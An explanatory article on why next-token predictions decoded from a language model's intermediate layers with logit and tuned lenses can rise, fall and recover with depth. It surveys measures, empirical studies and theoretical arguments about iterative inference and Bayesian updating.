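# Why intermediate-layer predictions in language models change non-monotonically with depth

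## What is a prediction at an intermediate layer?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Most current models are transformers, which build up this output over a stack of layers, often several dozen. The model's actual prediction comes from the last layer, but every layer produces a vector of the same size, so researchers can also decode the earlier vectors as though the model had stopped there. These provisional predictions usually improve with depth, but sometimes the right answer rises near the top of the ranking, falls and rises again, or ranks first halfway through the network but not at the end. There are several proposed explanations, one of which is that the decoding method itself produces these reversals.

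### From text to scores

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Different models split text differently. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool that shows non-experts the inside of a model, gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes up four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 in the largest GPT-2). It keeps one vector at every token position, and each layer changes it. This running vector is called the residual stream.

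Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention brings information to each position from itself and earlier positions, but not from later ones. When a model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", it predicts the next token at the position of "in", and information about "Eiffel" can reach that position only through attention. The MLP is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

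Both parts add their results to the residual stream and overwrite nothing. At any depth, then, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out. Whatever one layer has added stays in the sum until a later layer adds its negative. If $h_l$ is the vector at one position after $l$ layers, the update is

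$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

where $F_l$ is everything the next layer computes, attention and MLP together. (It also depends on the vectors at earlier positions, which the notation leaves out.)

Some recent models do not fit this formula. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes two models that replace the single stream with several parallel ones. At each layer, a small matrix mixes the streams before the layer adds its output, so the old contents do not pass through unchanged. Most research on intermediate predictions uses models with one stream, such as GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Qwen.

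After the last layer, two steps turn the vector into a prediction. A final normalisation rescales it to a standard size. Then the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary, multiplies it and gives one score per token, called a logit. The more closely the vector lines up with a token's row, the higher that token's logit. A function called softmax converts the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

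$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

### The logit lens

In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist applied these last two steps to vectors from the middle of GPT-2. In the results, published in *interpreting GPT*, the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, but many gave rough guesses of the right general kind, and later layers gave better ones. After the words "GPT-3, an", the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". The method became known as the logit lens, and "lens" now refers to any method that decodes an intermediate vector into scores over the vocabulary.

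A short derivation in Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, makes clear what the trick amounts to. Apply the update formula repeatedly, from layer $l$ to the last layer $L$, and the model's real output is

$$\text{logits} = W_U \,\text{Norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)\Big)$$

This is exact for every $l$. It only divides the final sum into what the stream already contains and what the remaining layers will add. Now set all of the remaining updates to zero:

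$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U \,\text{Norm}(h_l)$$

A prediction at layer $l$ is therefore the model's prediction "assuming nothing more is added to the residual stream" (*What do your logits know?*, 2026). Nothing more is added after the last layer, so there the lens gives the model's real output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports checking this on every prompt, which is an easy way to catch a normalisation step that the code has left out or applied twice.

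The model never outputs these intermediate predictions, and the derivation does not imply that later layers use them. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) interprets the logit lens as a measure of how close the stream is to a state from which the answer could be read off directly. This measure does not determine what the stream would become after further processing. Lincroft and colleagues warn that a vector may also contain information that later layers need but that does not show up among the top tokens.

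The method need not have worked even this well. As nostalgebraist observed, a network could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate the vector in some arbitrary way at each layer. No information would be lost, but the lens's output would be meaningless. Two features of real transformers make this unlikely. First, each layer adds to its input, so the easiest thing for it to learn is to leave the input alone. This tends to keep the layers in a shared basis, meaning that the same direction represents the same thing at different depths. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one.

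That argument is about tendencies, and it depends on the architecture. It applies to models that normalise only the copy of the stream that each layer takes as input, which Belrose and colleagues say is by far the more common design among leading models. Other transformers normalise the stream itself after every addition. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, explains that in these models one cannot simply apply the final steps to an intermediate vector, because the vector has not gone through the normalisations in the layers between.

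Two later methods adjust the vector before applying the unembedding. The tuned lens, from Belrose and colleagues, applies an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) trained separately for each layer to match the model's final output. The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, multiplies the vector by a matrix of the average first-order effects of that layer's activations on the final layer's activations at the same and later positions.

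### Four measures on a four-token vocabulary

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens, a residual stream of two numbers, and no normalisation. The prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in". At some middle layer the vector in the residual stream is (2, 1). The remaining layers together add (−0.5, 1), so the final vector is (1.5, 2).

| Token | Row of the unembedding | Middle logit | Middle probability | Middle rank | Final logit | Final probability | Final rank |
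|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.64 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Rome | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 2 | 0.54 | 1 |
| London | (1, −2) | 0 | 0.09 | 3 | −2.5 | 0.01 | 4 |
| the | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.03 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 3 |

We compute each token's logit by multiplying the vector by the token's row, number by number, and adding the results. For London at the middle layer, this gives 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. A token's rank is its position when the logits are sorted from highest to lowest, so rank 1 is the top prediction.

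The other two common measures compare a layer with the final output. Top-1 agreement records whether the two have the same top token, which here they do not. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, report the same thing in reverse, as a "decision flip rate": the share of a layer's top tokens that differ from the final ones. KL divergence takes in the whole distribution. With $p_L$ for the final probabilities and $p_l$ for those at layer $l$, it is

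$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, p_l) = \sum_i p_L(i)\,\log\frac{p_L(i)}{p_l(i)}$$

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.38 with natural logarithms. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not a distance because swapping them changes the value. Commenters on nostalgebraist's post raised this objection, and nostalgebraist conceded that it had been misleading to describe the prediction as "jumping" and then gliding along a path. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), which applies lenses to models of proteins, pairs its comparison of distributions with top-1 overlap. Comparing longer lists of top tokens would not be very informative there, because the vocabulary is little more than the amino-acid alphabet.

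A token's probability can change while its rank stays the same. Doubling all the middle-layer logits raises the probability of Paris from 0.64 to 0.86, and halving them lowers it to 0.46. Paris stays in first place because multiplying every logit by the same positive number cannot change their order. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this kind of rescaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the top choice. So the top token's probability may fall at some depth only because all the logits have shrunk by the same factor. Rescaling doesn't affect rank, but the top token has rank 1 whether it leads by a little or a lot, and a tiny change in two close logits can swap their ranks.

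A token's rank also depends on which other tokens are ranked. Curth and colleagues use puzzles whose answers are all family relations, and score each layer against both the entire vocabulary and only the fourteen permitted words ("mother", "nephew" and so on). In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) study multiple-choice questions and rank only the four option labels, so the worst possible rank is 4 and guessing gives an average rank of 2.5. The label that ranks first among these four can still be thousands of places down in the full vocabulary.

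### The correct token and the final token

In the example above, Paris goes from rank 1 to rank 2 while Rome goes from rank 2 to rank 1. Although both plots describe the same two vectors, a plot of Paris's rank shows a right answer being lost, while a plot of Rome's rank shows a prediction steadily converging.

People often confuse these quantities, and the original plots make that easy to do. The 2020 rank plots show the rank of the model's own final top guess, "not the true token", as nostalgebraist notes. At one position in the test passage, the text "model with 175" continues with "billion". GPT-2's top guess was "million" partway through the layers and a comma at the end, so the plot for that position shows the rank of the comma.

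The choice of measure limits what a curve can show. The token that the model finally outputs has rank 1 at the last layer by definition. Top-1 agreement with the final output must also end at 100 per cent, and KL divergence from it must end at zero. These curves can rise and fall at intermediate layers, but because their endpoints are fixed, they cannot show that a prediction was correct at an intermediate layer and wrong at the last. Showing that requires the correct token's rank or probability, or the accuracy, at each layer.

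Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal report both how highly each layer ranks the model's eventual choice and how often it ranks the correct option first. A layer can score high on the first measure and low on the second. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 100 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. The average rank of the option the model would eventually choose was 2.22 just before layer 25 and 1.05 at layer 25, so the choice was nearly settled by then. Over the same step, the share of questions with the correct option in first place rose from 24 to 40 per cent, which means the model had mostly settled on wrong answers.

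Tracking the final token is still useful. *LLM Microscope* (2025) feeds its rank at each layer, along with other measures, to a classifier that estimates whether the answer is right. Sometimes there is also no correct token to track instead. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran, a participant typed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank high at several layers before the last layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The prediction changed, but without a correct answer to compare against, we can't say whether it got better or worse.

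### Three shapes

The prediction trajectory is the sequence of decoded predictions from the first layer to the last. It is non-monotonic if it moves both towards and away from the correct answer as depth increases. When nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a passage that called for repeating the word "plasma", the word became the top prediction only in the very last layers. A late jump like this does not by itself make a trajectory non-monotonic, because the predictions may never have moved away from the correct answer.

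In one pattern, the prediction gets worse before recovering. For example, the correct token's rank might be 40, 3, 25 and then 1 at successively deeper layers. Someone who saw only the final output, which is correct, would not notice the dip.

Another pattern is a middle-layer peak followed by a fall, where the correct answer's rank goes, for instance, 40, 1, 1, 6. The model ends up wrong even though an intermediate layer ranked the answer first. Researchers call it overthinking when a middle layer is more accurate than the final one over a whole set of questions. Curth and colleagues found a large case in Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model. On family puzzles with ten relations to combine, its top token was correct up to 50 per cent of the time at intermediate layers but 10 per cent of the time at the end. The final top token was often a blank made of underscores, which they suspect is partly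 because they did not use the prompt format from the model's later training. The fall in accuracy may therefore be due as much to the prompt as to the model's depth.

The remaining shape is repeated switching of the top token, for example from A to C, back to A, then to B. Gupta and colleagues describe this in Pythia-6.9B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The four option letters rise to the top of the ranking in the first half of the network, and after that the top letter keeps changing. In the Qwen model, too, the order of the options fluctuated on most questions before layer 25. Accuracy in those layers was close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so much of this early switching may only reflect small differences between scores that don't yet carry information about the answer.

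All three shapes can appear in a single example or in an average over many, and the average may differ in shape from its examples. If the correct token's rank runs 1, 2, 1 across layers for one question and 2, 1, 2 for another, the average is 1.5 at every layer, although both trajectories reverse direction. A smooth average is therefore weak evidence about single examples. A falling accuracy curve is much stronger evidence, because accuracy can only drop if some examples go from right to wrong. Curth and colleagues used 100 stories for each puzzle length, so a drop from 50 to 10 per cent means that for at least 40 of those stories the model ranked the right answer first at a middle layer but not at the final one.

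## How do predictions change from layer to layer?

The earliest evidence, from GPT-2, shows mostly steady improvement. In *interpreting GPT*, the intermediate predictions move gradually towards the final one and often come close to it long before the last layer. They can pass through nonsense and rough guesses first, though some positions skip one or both. Later layers replace many of the early guesses. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", one early guess would have completed the last word as "autoreceptor", but later layers correctly changed it to "autoregressive".

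nostalgebraist was surprised that "plasma" ranked poorly until the last few layers. The passage contains the words "when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say", so a simple rule of continuing any repetition would predict "plasma" straight away. But at the position where the word first appeared, later layers still ranked it unusually high for an input token. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare words so that later layers can copy them, but noted that this did not explain why "G" and "PT", the two halves of "GPT", ranked worse in another passage.

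We can't tell from these plots how common reversals are. They cover only a few passages, and the main ones omit every second layer, so a token could lose the top rank for one layer without the plot showing it. The plots also track the model's final prediction, which is sometimes wrong.

### Early guesses are mostly common words

Gupta and colleagues measured the replacement of early guesses in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They cut off passages from English Wikipedia at random points and used the tuned lens to read the top token at every layer. They also sorted each model's vocabulary by how often the tokens occur in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens, which include "the", make up about a quarter of the text.

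At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the top guesses were among these ten common tokens, compared with only about a third of the final predictions. The model had replaced about 80 per cent of those common-word guesses by the last layer. When the first layer's guess was outside the hundred most common tokens, the model replaced it almost every time. Across the four models, roughly 60 to 80 per cent of early top guesses had changed by the last layer.

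The top token changes a great deal, but this doesn't mean that the correct token often falls. If the first guess is "the" and the correct word is "harbour", dropping "the" does no harm, and "harbour" may climb at every layer. The correct token starts in front only when the next word really is "the", and then mostly by luck.

According to Gupta and colleagues, the first layers predict common words because they have gathered little context. Without context, the best guess for the next word is "the". But the tuned lens could produce this pattern on its own. It is trained to match the model's final output, and when a vector is uninformative, the best it can do is predict from overall word frequencies.

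Two tests checked whether the tuned lens itself favors common tokens. The first compared the average probability each token receives at intermediate layers with its average at the last layer. The two were about equal, so the lens does not give common tokens extra probability overall. The second test retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a far less common word. In the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most frequent top guess.

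The retraining result shows that "the" does not lead merely because it dominates the loss. It is weaker evidence against the broader worry that the lens falls back on word frequencies, because the other common tokens kept their full weight. If their rows in the unembedding resemble the row for "the", a lens that learns to raise them will raise "the" as well. The comparison of averages doesn't rule out this worry either, since a lens that relied on word frequencies would pass it easily. Both results are consistent with the early vectors containing little about the next word that the lens can decode. Neither establishes whether "the" is a candidate prediction in the network itself.

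With the logit lens, by contrast, tokens outside the thousand most common dominate the early layers' predictions. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode those layers. They note that this rarer group contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a more or less arbitrary guess will usually land in it. Because the choice of lens affects whether common or rare tokens dominate at the start, a rise or fall in the first few layers is hard to interpret.

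The layer at which a model's final prediction first reaches rank 1 depends on the kind of word. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" or "a" first reached rank 1 at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. Depth also varied within Pythia's correct three-token answers to factual questions, where the first token emerged at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. The tokens already written can leave few ways to continue an answer, as "New York" does.

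Gupta and colleagues also recorded the last layer at which the predicted token crossed a given rank, and found similar patterns. If a token reaches rank 1 and stays there, its first and last crossings are the same. Comparing the two for each token would therefore show how many predictions lost rank 1 and regained it, but the published curves show only averages for each crossing.

### Choosing among fixed options

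Multiple-choice questions make the changes easier to follow because they have only a few possible answers. Gupta and colleagues gave each model four worked examples and then a question, and tracked the average rank of every permitted answer. These answers were the four option letters for MMLU, and "positive" and "negative" for SST, a test that asks whether a sentence expresses a good or bad opinion. Both the letters and the sentiment labels usually rose to the top within the first half of the network. Pythia then switched between letters, somewhat favoring A in the middle layers, and on SST "positive" ranked above "negative" on average until the last layer.

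Such a preference can be mistaken for knowledge. A model that leans towards "positive" will appear to reach the right answer early for favourable sentences and late for unfavourable ones. Similarly, when the correct option on an MMLU question is A, it may lead in the middle layers only because the model prefers A, and then lose. Counting this as the loss of a correct answer requires knowing how often A leads when it is wrong.

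The two stages do not depend on the lens. Gupta and colleagues checked them with activation patching. They took the vector at the answer position while the model was working on an SST question and substituted it for the corresponding vector, at the same layer, while the model was working on an MMLU question. Pythia still answered with a letter if they did this in an early layer, but if they did it in a late layer, it answered "positive" or "negative" even though the question offered only A, B, C and D. The switch happened near the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the permitted answers at the top.

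The match held for GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B but failed for Llama3-8B. In that model, "neutral" ranked near the top on the sentiment task although it was not a permitted answer, and a lower-case letter sometimes replaced a capital on MMLU, so the lens put the changeover too late. The experiment shows only when the kind of answer becomes fixed, so it does not test the switching among the letters.

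Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal studied when a model settles on one option. They applied the logit lens to four models on 100 questions from each of four datasets, with each question cut down to four options. They define the "hard decision layer" as the layer at which the average rank of the model's eventual choice improves the most. Some layer must show the largest improvement, so every model has a hard decision layer by definition. However, they found that this improvement was large and tended to come at the same depth in different datasets. It came at layer 25 of 36 in Qwen on all four datasets, at layer 20 of 32 in Mistral, and at layer 32 or 33 of 40 in IBM's Granite. In Llama, it came at layer 18 of 32 on three datasets and at layer 23 on the fourth.

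| Model and dataset | Decision layer | Accuracy just before | Accuracy at that layer | Final accuracy | Average rank of eventual choice at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 25 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| Qwen, QASC | 25 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 1.04 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 1.09 |
| Qwen, SuperGPQA | 25 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.05 |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 18 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 1.52 |
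| Llama, QASC | 18 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 1.42 |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 18 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.97 |
| Llama, SuperGPQA | 23 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 1.58 |

The spread of the ranks supports the view that Qwen's early switching was close to random. If four options are shuffled at random, the rank of any one of them has a standard deviation of 1.12. Just before layer 25, the standard deviation for Qwen's eventual choice was about 1.1 on every dataset, so the earlier switches reversed hardly any preference.

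From layer 25 on, Qwen rarely changed its top option. Llama was much less settled. At layer 18, its eventual choice on MMLU-Pro had an average rank of 1.97. Since the lowest possible rank is fourth, the eventual choice was not yet first on at least about a third of the questions. Most of the later changes were improvements, as Llama's accuracy rose from 0.45 to 0.59 by the end.

On SuperGPQA, Llama's accuracy instead fell after the decision layer, from 0.41 to 0.32, so at least nine of the 100 questions went from right to wrong. This is the only clear fall among the 16 pairs of model and dataset. Qwen's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by one question, and accuracy rose in the other 14 pairs. Llama's fall may be partly chance, since accuracy on 100 questions has a sampling error of about five percentage points and Llama was not far above guessing. When Llama was fine-tuned on similar questions,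 its accuracy on SuperGPQA rose after the decision layer, from 0.31 to 0.40.

The labels also affect how much the late layers appear to contribute. With Roman numerals as labels for the QASC options, Qwen's accuracy was 0.57 at layer 25 and 0.77 at the end, whereas with letters it barely changed after layer 25. The authors also warn that the prediction at a middle layer may be the right option in another form, such as "b" or "second", which they would not count as correct, so some answers that look wrong there could be right.

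A model settles on wrong answers in much the same way as on right ones. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used the tuned lens on five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets. The average probability of the model's eventual choice rose sharply at similar layers whether or not that choice was correct. They also measured prediction depth, the layer after which the top answer no longer changes. Wrong answers tended to settle a little later, but the correlation was mostly below 0.3. Prediction depth leaves out what happened before the answer settled. If answer B leads at layer 10, loses to C and leads again from layer 20 on, the prediction depth is 20, the same as if B had first taken the lead at layer 20.

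### How often does the answer get worse first?

There is no good estimate of how often a correct answer falls in rank and then recovers, partly because it is hard to decide what should count. Under the strict definition, even a drop from 9,000th place to 11,000th makes a trajectory non-monotonic. Most trajectories probably meet that definition, since small shifts are common among thousands of low scores. A drop from first place to sixth matters more, because a model that stopped at that layer would give a different answer. The available counts mostly concern first place.

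The largest count comes from *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), which applied the tuned lens to the 12-layer GPT-2 Small at 204,800 positions in Wikipedia articles. The share of positions with the correct token in first place rose at every layer and reached 39.0 per cent at the last. However, 53.0 per cent of tokens were never correct at any layer, so the other 47.0 per cent were correct at one or more layers. The difference between 47.0 and 39.0 per cent means that 8 per cent of all tokens, or about one in six of those ever correct, were correct at an earlier layer but wrong in the output.

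The same figures show at which layers correct predictions are lost. If none were lost, accuracy would rise at each layer by exactly the share of tokens predicted correctly for the first time, but it always rose by less. The table gives the last four layers. Balogh numbers layers from 0, so layer 11 is the last.

| Layer | Correct at this layer | Correct for the first time | Rise in accuracy (percentage points) | Net loss among tokens correct earlier |
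|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 29.7% | 6.0% | 5.1 | 0.9% |
| 9 | 34.9% | 5.9% | 5.2 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 37.3% | 3.7% | 2.4 | 1.3% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 3.0% | 1.7 | 1.3% |

The final column is the share of tokens that lost first place minus the share that regained it. It is positive at all 12 layers, including the eight that the table leaves out. The average accuracy curve rises smoothly only because new correct predictions outnumber these losses. (The average error of tuned-lens predictions likewise tends to fall with depth, as Belrose and colleagues found, and it can hide individual losses in the same way.)

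Some of the 8 per cent were probably lucky guesses. For nearly 10 per cent of tokens, the model's top guess was first correct before the first layer or just after it. If GPT-2 Small resembles the models that Gupta and colleagues studied, its top guess at that depth is usually a common word, which will sometimes be right whatever the context. When later layers use the context and switch to another word, the model loses an answer that was correct only by chance. Balogh's figures do not separate these cases from answers that the model had worked out and then dropped.

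In another respect, 8 per cent is too low, because it leaves out every correct token that lost first place and regained it before the end. It also leaves out falls further down the ranking. Balogh counted movements in both directions for the last layer's MLP. At 77,950 positions where seven neurons that mark ordinary, predictable text were all active, this MLP moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times. Accuracy therefore rose, even though the correct token's average probability fell by 0.02.

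Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, comes closer to measuring recovery. The models had to answer a question from several documents, only one of which contained the answer. Using the logit lens, Kongmanee recorded the first layer at which the correct token ranked first and the layer from which it stayed first. A gap between these layers means that the token lost first place and later regained it.

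The correct token first appeared at a similar depth wherever the relevant document was placed, but on average over ten runs it took many more layers to become final when the document was in the middle of the input than when it was at the beginning or the end. The model was also least accurate when the document was in the middle. This suggests that answers lose first place and recover more often when the relevant text is harder to use. However, an average gap can't show how many answers did so, because a gap of six layers could mean six layers for every question or twelve for half of them and none for the rest. The first appearance may also have been an artifact of the logit lens.

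In *LayerLens*, a student project, Rathi (2026) used the logit lens to follow the rank of the correct next token at 36,323 positions in news, scientific abstracts, stories, tweets and code, and sorted the tokens by how their rank changed across layers. In a small Qwen model with 28 layers, 6,308 tokens rose smoothly and early, 6,017 rose only in the last quarter of the network, and 23,998 were "flat or erratic". The last group, about two-thirds of the total, combines tokens that ranked poorly throughout with tokens whose rank swung up and down. Rathi does not say how many there were of each, so the group's size does not give a reversal rate. Rathi describes the whole group as never cleanly entering the top 100, yet 41.5 per cent of its members ranked first at some layer.

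About 28 per cent of the late risers ranked first at some layer, but only 14 per cent were correct at the last layer, even though Rathi accepted synonyms there. So at least one in seven of these tokens seems to have ranked first and then lost that rank. This figure is rough because the 28 per cent includes layers before layer 10, where Rathi considers the logit lens unreliable in this model, so some of the early successes may be noise.

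A prediction can still change after a long stable stretch. Rathi looked for the first point at which a token's rank stayed exactly the same for five layers and compared the prediction there with the final one. The two agreed for 95.7 per cent of tokens, but this figure includes tokens that never reached such a stretch. Those were counted as stable at the last layer, where agreement is automatic. For conjunctions, which settled earliest, the predictions agreed only 84.6 per cent of the time.

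*What do your logits know?* asks three vision-language models whether a certain object is in an image, and uses the tuned lens to count how many times the prediction flips between yes and no from one layer to the next. Predictions fluctuated considerably in the early and middle layers before converging. They flipped more often when the researchers added noise to the image, and when the object was less prominent. Because there are only two answers, a prediction that flips twice has moved both towards the right answer and away from it, which makes its trajectory non-monotonic. However, the study reports the average number of flips, and the same average can come from a few questions that flip many times or from many that flip once. The researchers also trained the lenses on ordinary text, so the early flips may partly reflect how well those lenses work on questions about images.

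In some tasks, the correct answer appears only in late layers. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tracked the answers to addition problems across the layers of a model whose last layer is layer 44. For large numbers, the correct result appeared at around layers 35 to 40, and its probability and rank improved sharply at the last layer. For smaller sums, it appeared as early as layer 26 and ranked first by about layers 32 to 34. These curves are averages, so they could hide reversals in individual problems, but they don't show the correct answer taking an early lead and then losing it.

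A model that settles on a wrong answer in its late layers did not necessarily favour the right one earlier. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested five models on counting repeated tokens, and three failed. In those three, the wrong number became fixed between 85 and 93 per cent of the way through the network. The correct number was among the candidates but did not rank first. The clearest cases of models losing a correct answer that had ranked first come from prompts that contain false worked examples, where accuracy over a whole set of questions falls in the late layers.

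## Should each layer improve the prediction?

When a correct answer stops being the top prediction partway through a network, it makes sense to look for a fault only if we have reason to expect every layer to improve the prediction. Theory gives some reason to expect improvement on average, but much less to expect it in each individual case.

### Layers as small corrections

According to a view called iterative inference, a network forms a rough answer early and each later layer corrects it a little. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave this view a precise form for networks that classify images. Like transformers, these networks add each layer's output to a running vector. Training adjusts them to lower a number called the loss, which for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct next token.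 Let $\mathcal{L}(h_l)$ be the loss if the final classifier read the vector after layer $l$. The next layer adds $F_l(h_l)$. If this addition is small, the loss changes by about

$$\mathcal{L}(h_{l+1}) - \mathcal{L}(h_l) \approx F_l(h_l)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_l)}{\partial h_l}$$

The last factor is the gradient, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. If the layer's output points partly the opposite way, the product is negative and the loss falls. The final loss is the loss at any earlier layer plus all the later changes, so training that lowers the final loss favors layer outputs that point against the gradient.

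We can check this with the cosine similarity between a layer's output and the gradient, which is −1 for opposite directions and 1 for the same direction. In the image networks, the average was negative at every layer, most clearly in the later ones. Belrose and colleagues repeated the test on Pythia-6.9B with about 16 million tokens of text. At every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95 per cent of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, so most of each update is at right angles to the direction that would lower the loss fastest. The cosines were still far more negative than chance would produce, since only one in 20 pairs of random vectors of the same length had a cosine below −0.0006.

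The 95 per cent figure applies to whole texts, not single tokens. Each comparison covered all the positions in a text, more than eight million numbers in total, so an update that lowered the loss for the whole text could have raised it for many of its tokens.

Belrose and colleagues also replaced each layer in turn with one that adds nothing. Only the loss of the first layer did serious damage, as we would expect if the other layers make small corrections. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, cites self-repair as further support for iterative inference. In self-repair, later layers correct or reduce errors made by earlier ones, which implies that some layers make some predictions worse.

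The formula also holds only for small updates, and in two of the image networks the first few layers added vectors up to twice as long as the one they received. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that early layers mostly build new features and later layers refine them. In the last five blocks of a 110-layer network, they tracked borderline images, where a probability shift of less than 10 per cent would change whether the answer was right. These late blocks corrected many of the borderline images, but the loss rose on images that the network already classified correctly. The overall loss fell steadily from block to block on the training images, but it rose after the last block on new images.

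### Training scores only the final output

Standard training adds up the changes in loss and does not care about their order. Imagine two models that give the same token these losses at four successive layers:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Model B | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Both models end with a loss of 1 on this token, so they are equally good by the training objective. In model B, however, the correct token's decoded probability falls from 0.14 to 0.02 before it rises to 0.37. Iterative inference makes steady improvement likely, but the training objective doesn't require it. A layer may also do work that helps a later layer without improving the current readout.

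Reversals can occur even in networks trained to make good predictions at several depths. In *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity*, Jazbec, Allingham and colleagues (2023) studied image classifiers with several exits along their depth. Each exit has its own classifier, and training lowers the loss at all of them together. On a standard set of photographs, one such network became more accurate on average at each exit. But for about 25 per cent of the test images, the probability of the right class fell by at least 0.5 between one exit and a later one. About 30 per cent of the images were classified correctly at one exit and wrongly at a later one. For one image, the probability of the right class was about 0.75 at the second exit, near zero at the fourth, about 0.8 at the fifth and sixth, and near zero at the last.

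An unsuitable readout can't easily explain these reversals, because each classifier was trained for its own exit. Jazbec and colleagues point out that the training objective rewards good predictions at each exit but does not explicitly reward improvement from one exit to the next on the same image. The percentages come from a different kind of network and a different task, so they can't tell us how often language models reverse, but they do show that large reversals can occur even when the training objective includes every exit.

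### What an ideal reasoner would do

Even someone who handled evidence perfectly would sometimes lower the probability of the right answer. For example, this person might have to use clues to decide whether an unnamed animal, in fact a whale, is a mammal, a fish or a bird. The first clue is that it lives in the sea, which is true of 10 per cent of the mammals in this example, 80 per cent of the fish and 10 per cent of the birds. The second is that it feeds its young on milk. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of the clue if that candidate is correct, then rescales the results to sum to one.

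| | Mammal (correct) | Fish | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any clue | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chance of "lives in the sea" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| After the first clue | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Chance of "feeds its young on milk" | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| After both clues | 0.95 | 0.05 | under 0.01 |

The correct answer drops from first place to second and then returns to first, even though the reasoner has made no mistake. The ranking changes because whales are unusual mammals and the first clue was misleading.

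For the other nine mammals in ten, the first clue would be that the animal does not live in the sea, and the probability of "mammal" would rise to 0.65. Averaged over all the mammals, it rises from 0.50 to 0.60. Hart and Rinott (2022), in *Posterior Probabilities*, show that this holds in general: if the reasoner's assumptions are correct, new evidence never lowers the truth's probability on average. The same is true of its logarithm, often called the log score. When the truth is $\theta$ and the clue is $x$, the log score changes by the logarithm of $P(x \mid \theta)/P(x)$. The average change is

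$$\sum_x P(x \mid \theta)\,\log\frac{P(x \mid \theta)}{P(x)} \;\ge\; 0$$

This is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. In the example the average log score for mammals goes from −0.69 to −0.57.

Accuracy behaves differently, and whether it rises or falls can depend on the choice of test questions. Before any clue, the reasoner guesses "mammal" every time and so gets all the mammals right. After the first clue, it gets only 90 per cent of them right, but its accuracy over all the animals rises from 50 to 69 per cent. Perfect updating can therefore lower accuracy on a selected set of questions, especially if someone chose them because they are tricky, but it cannot lower accuracy over the full range of questions.

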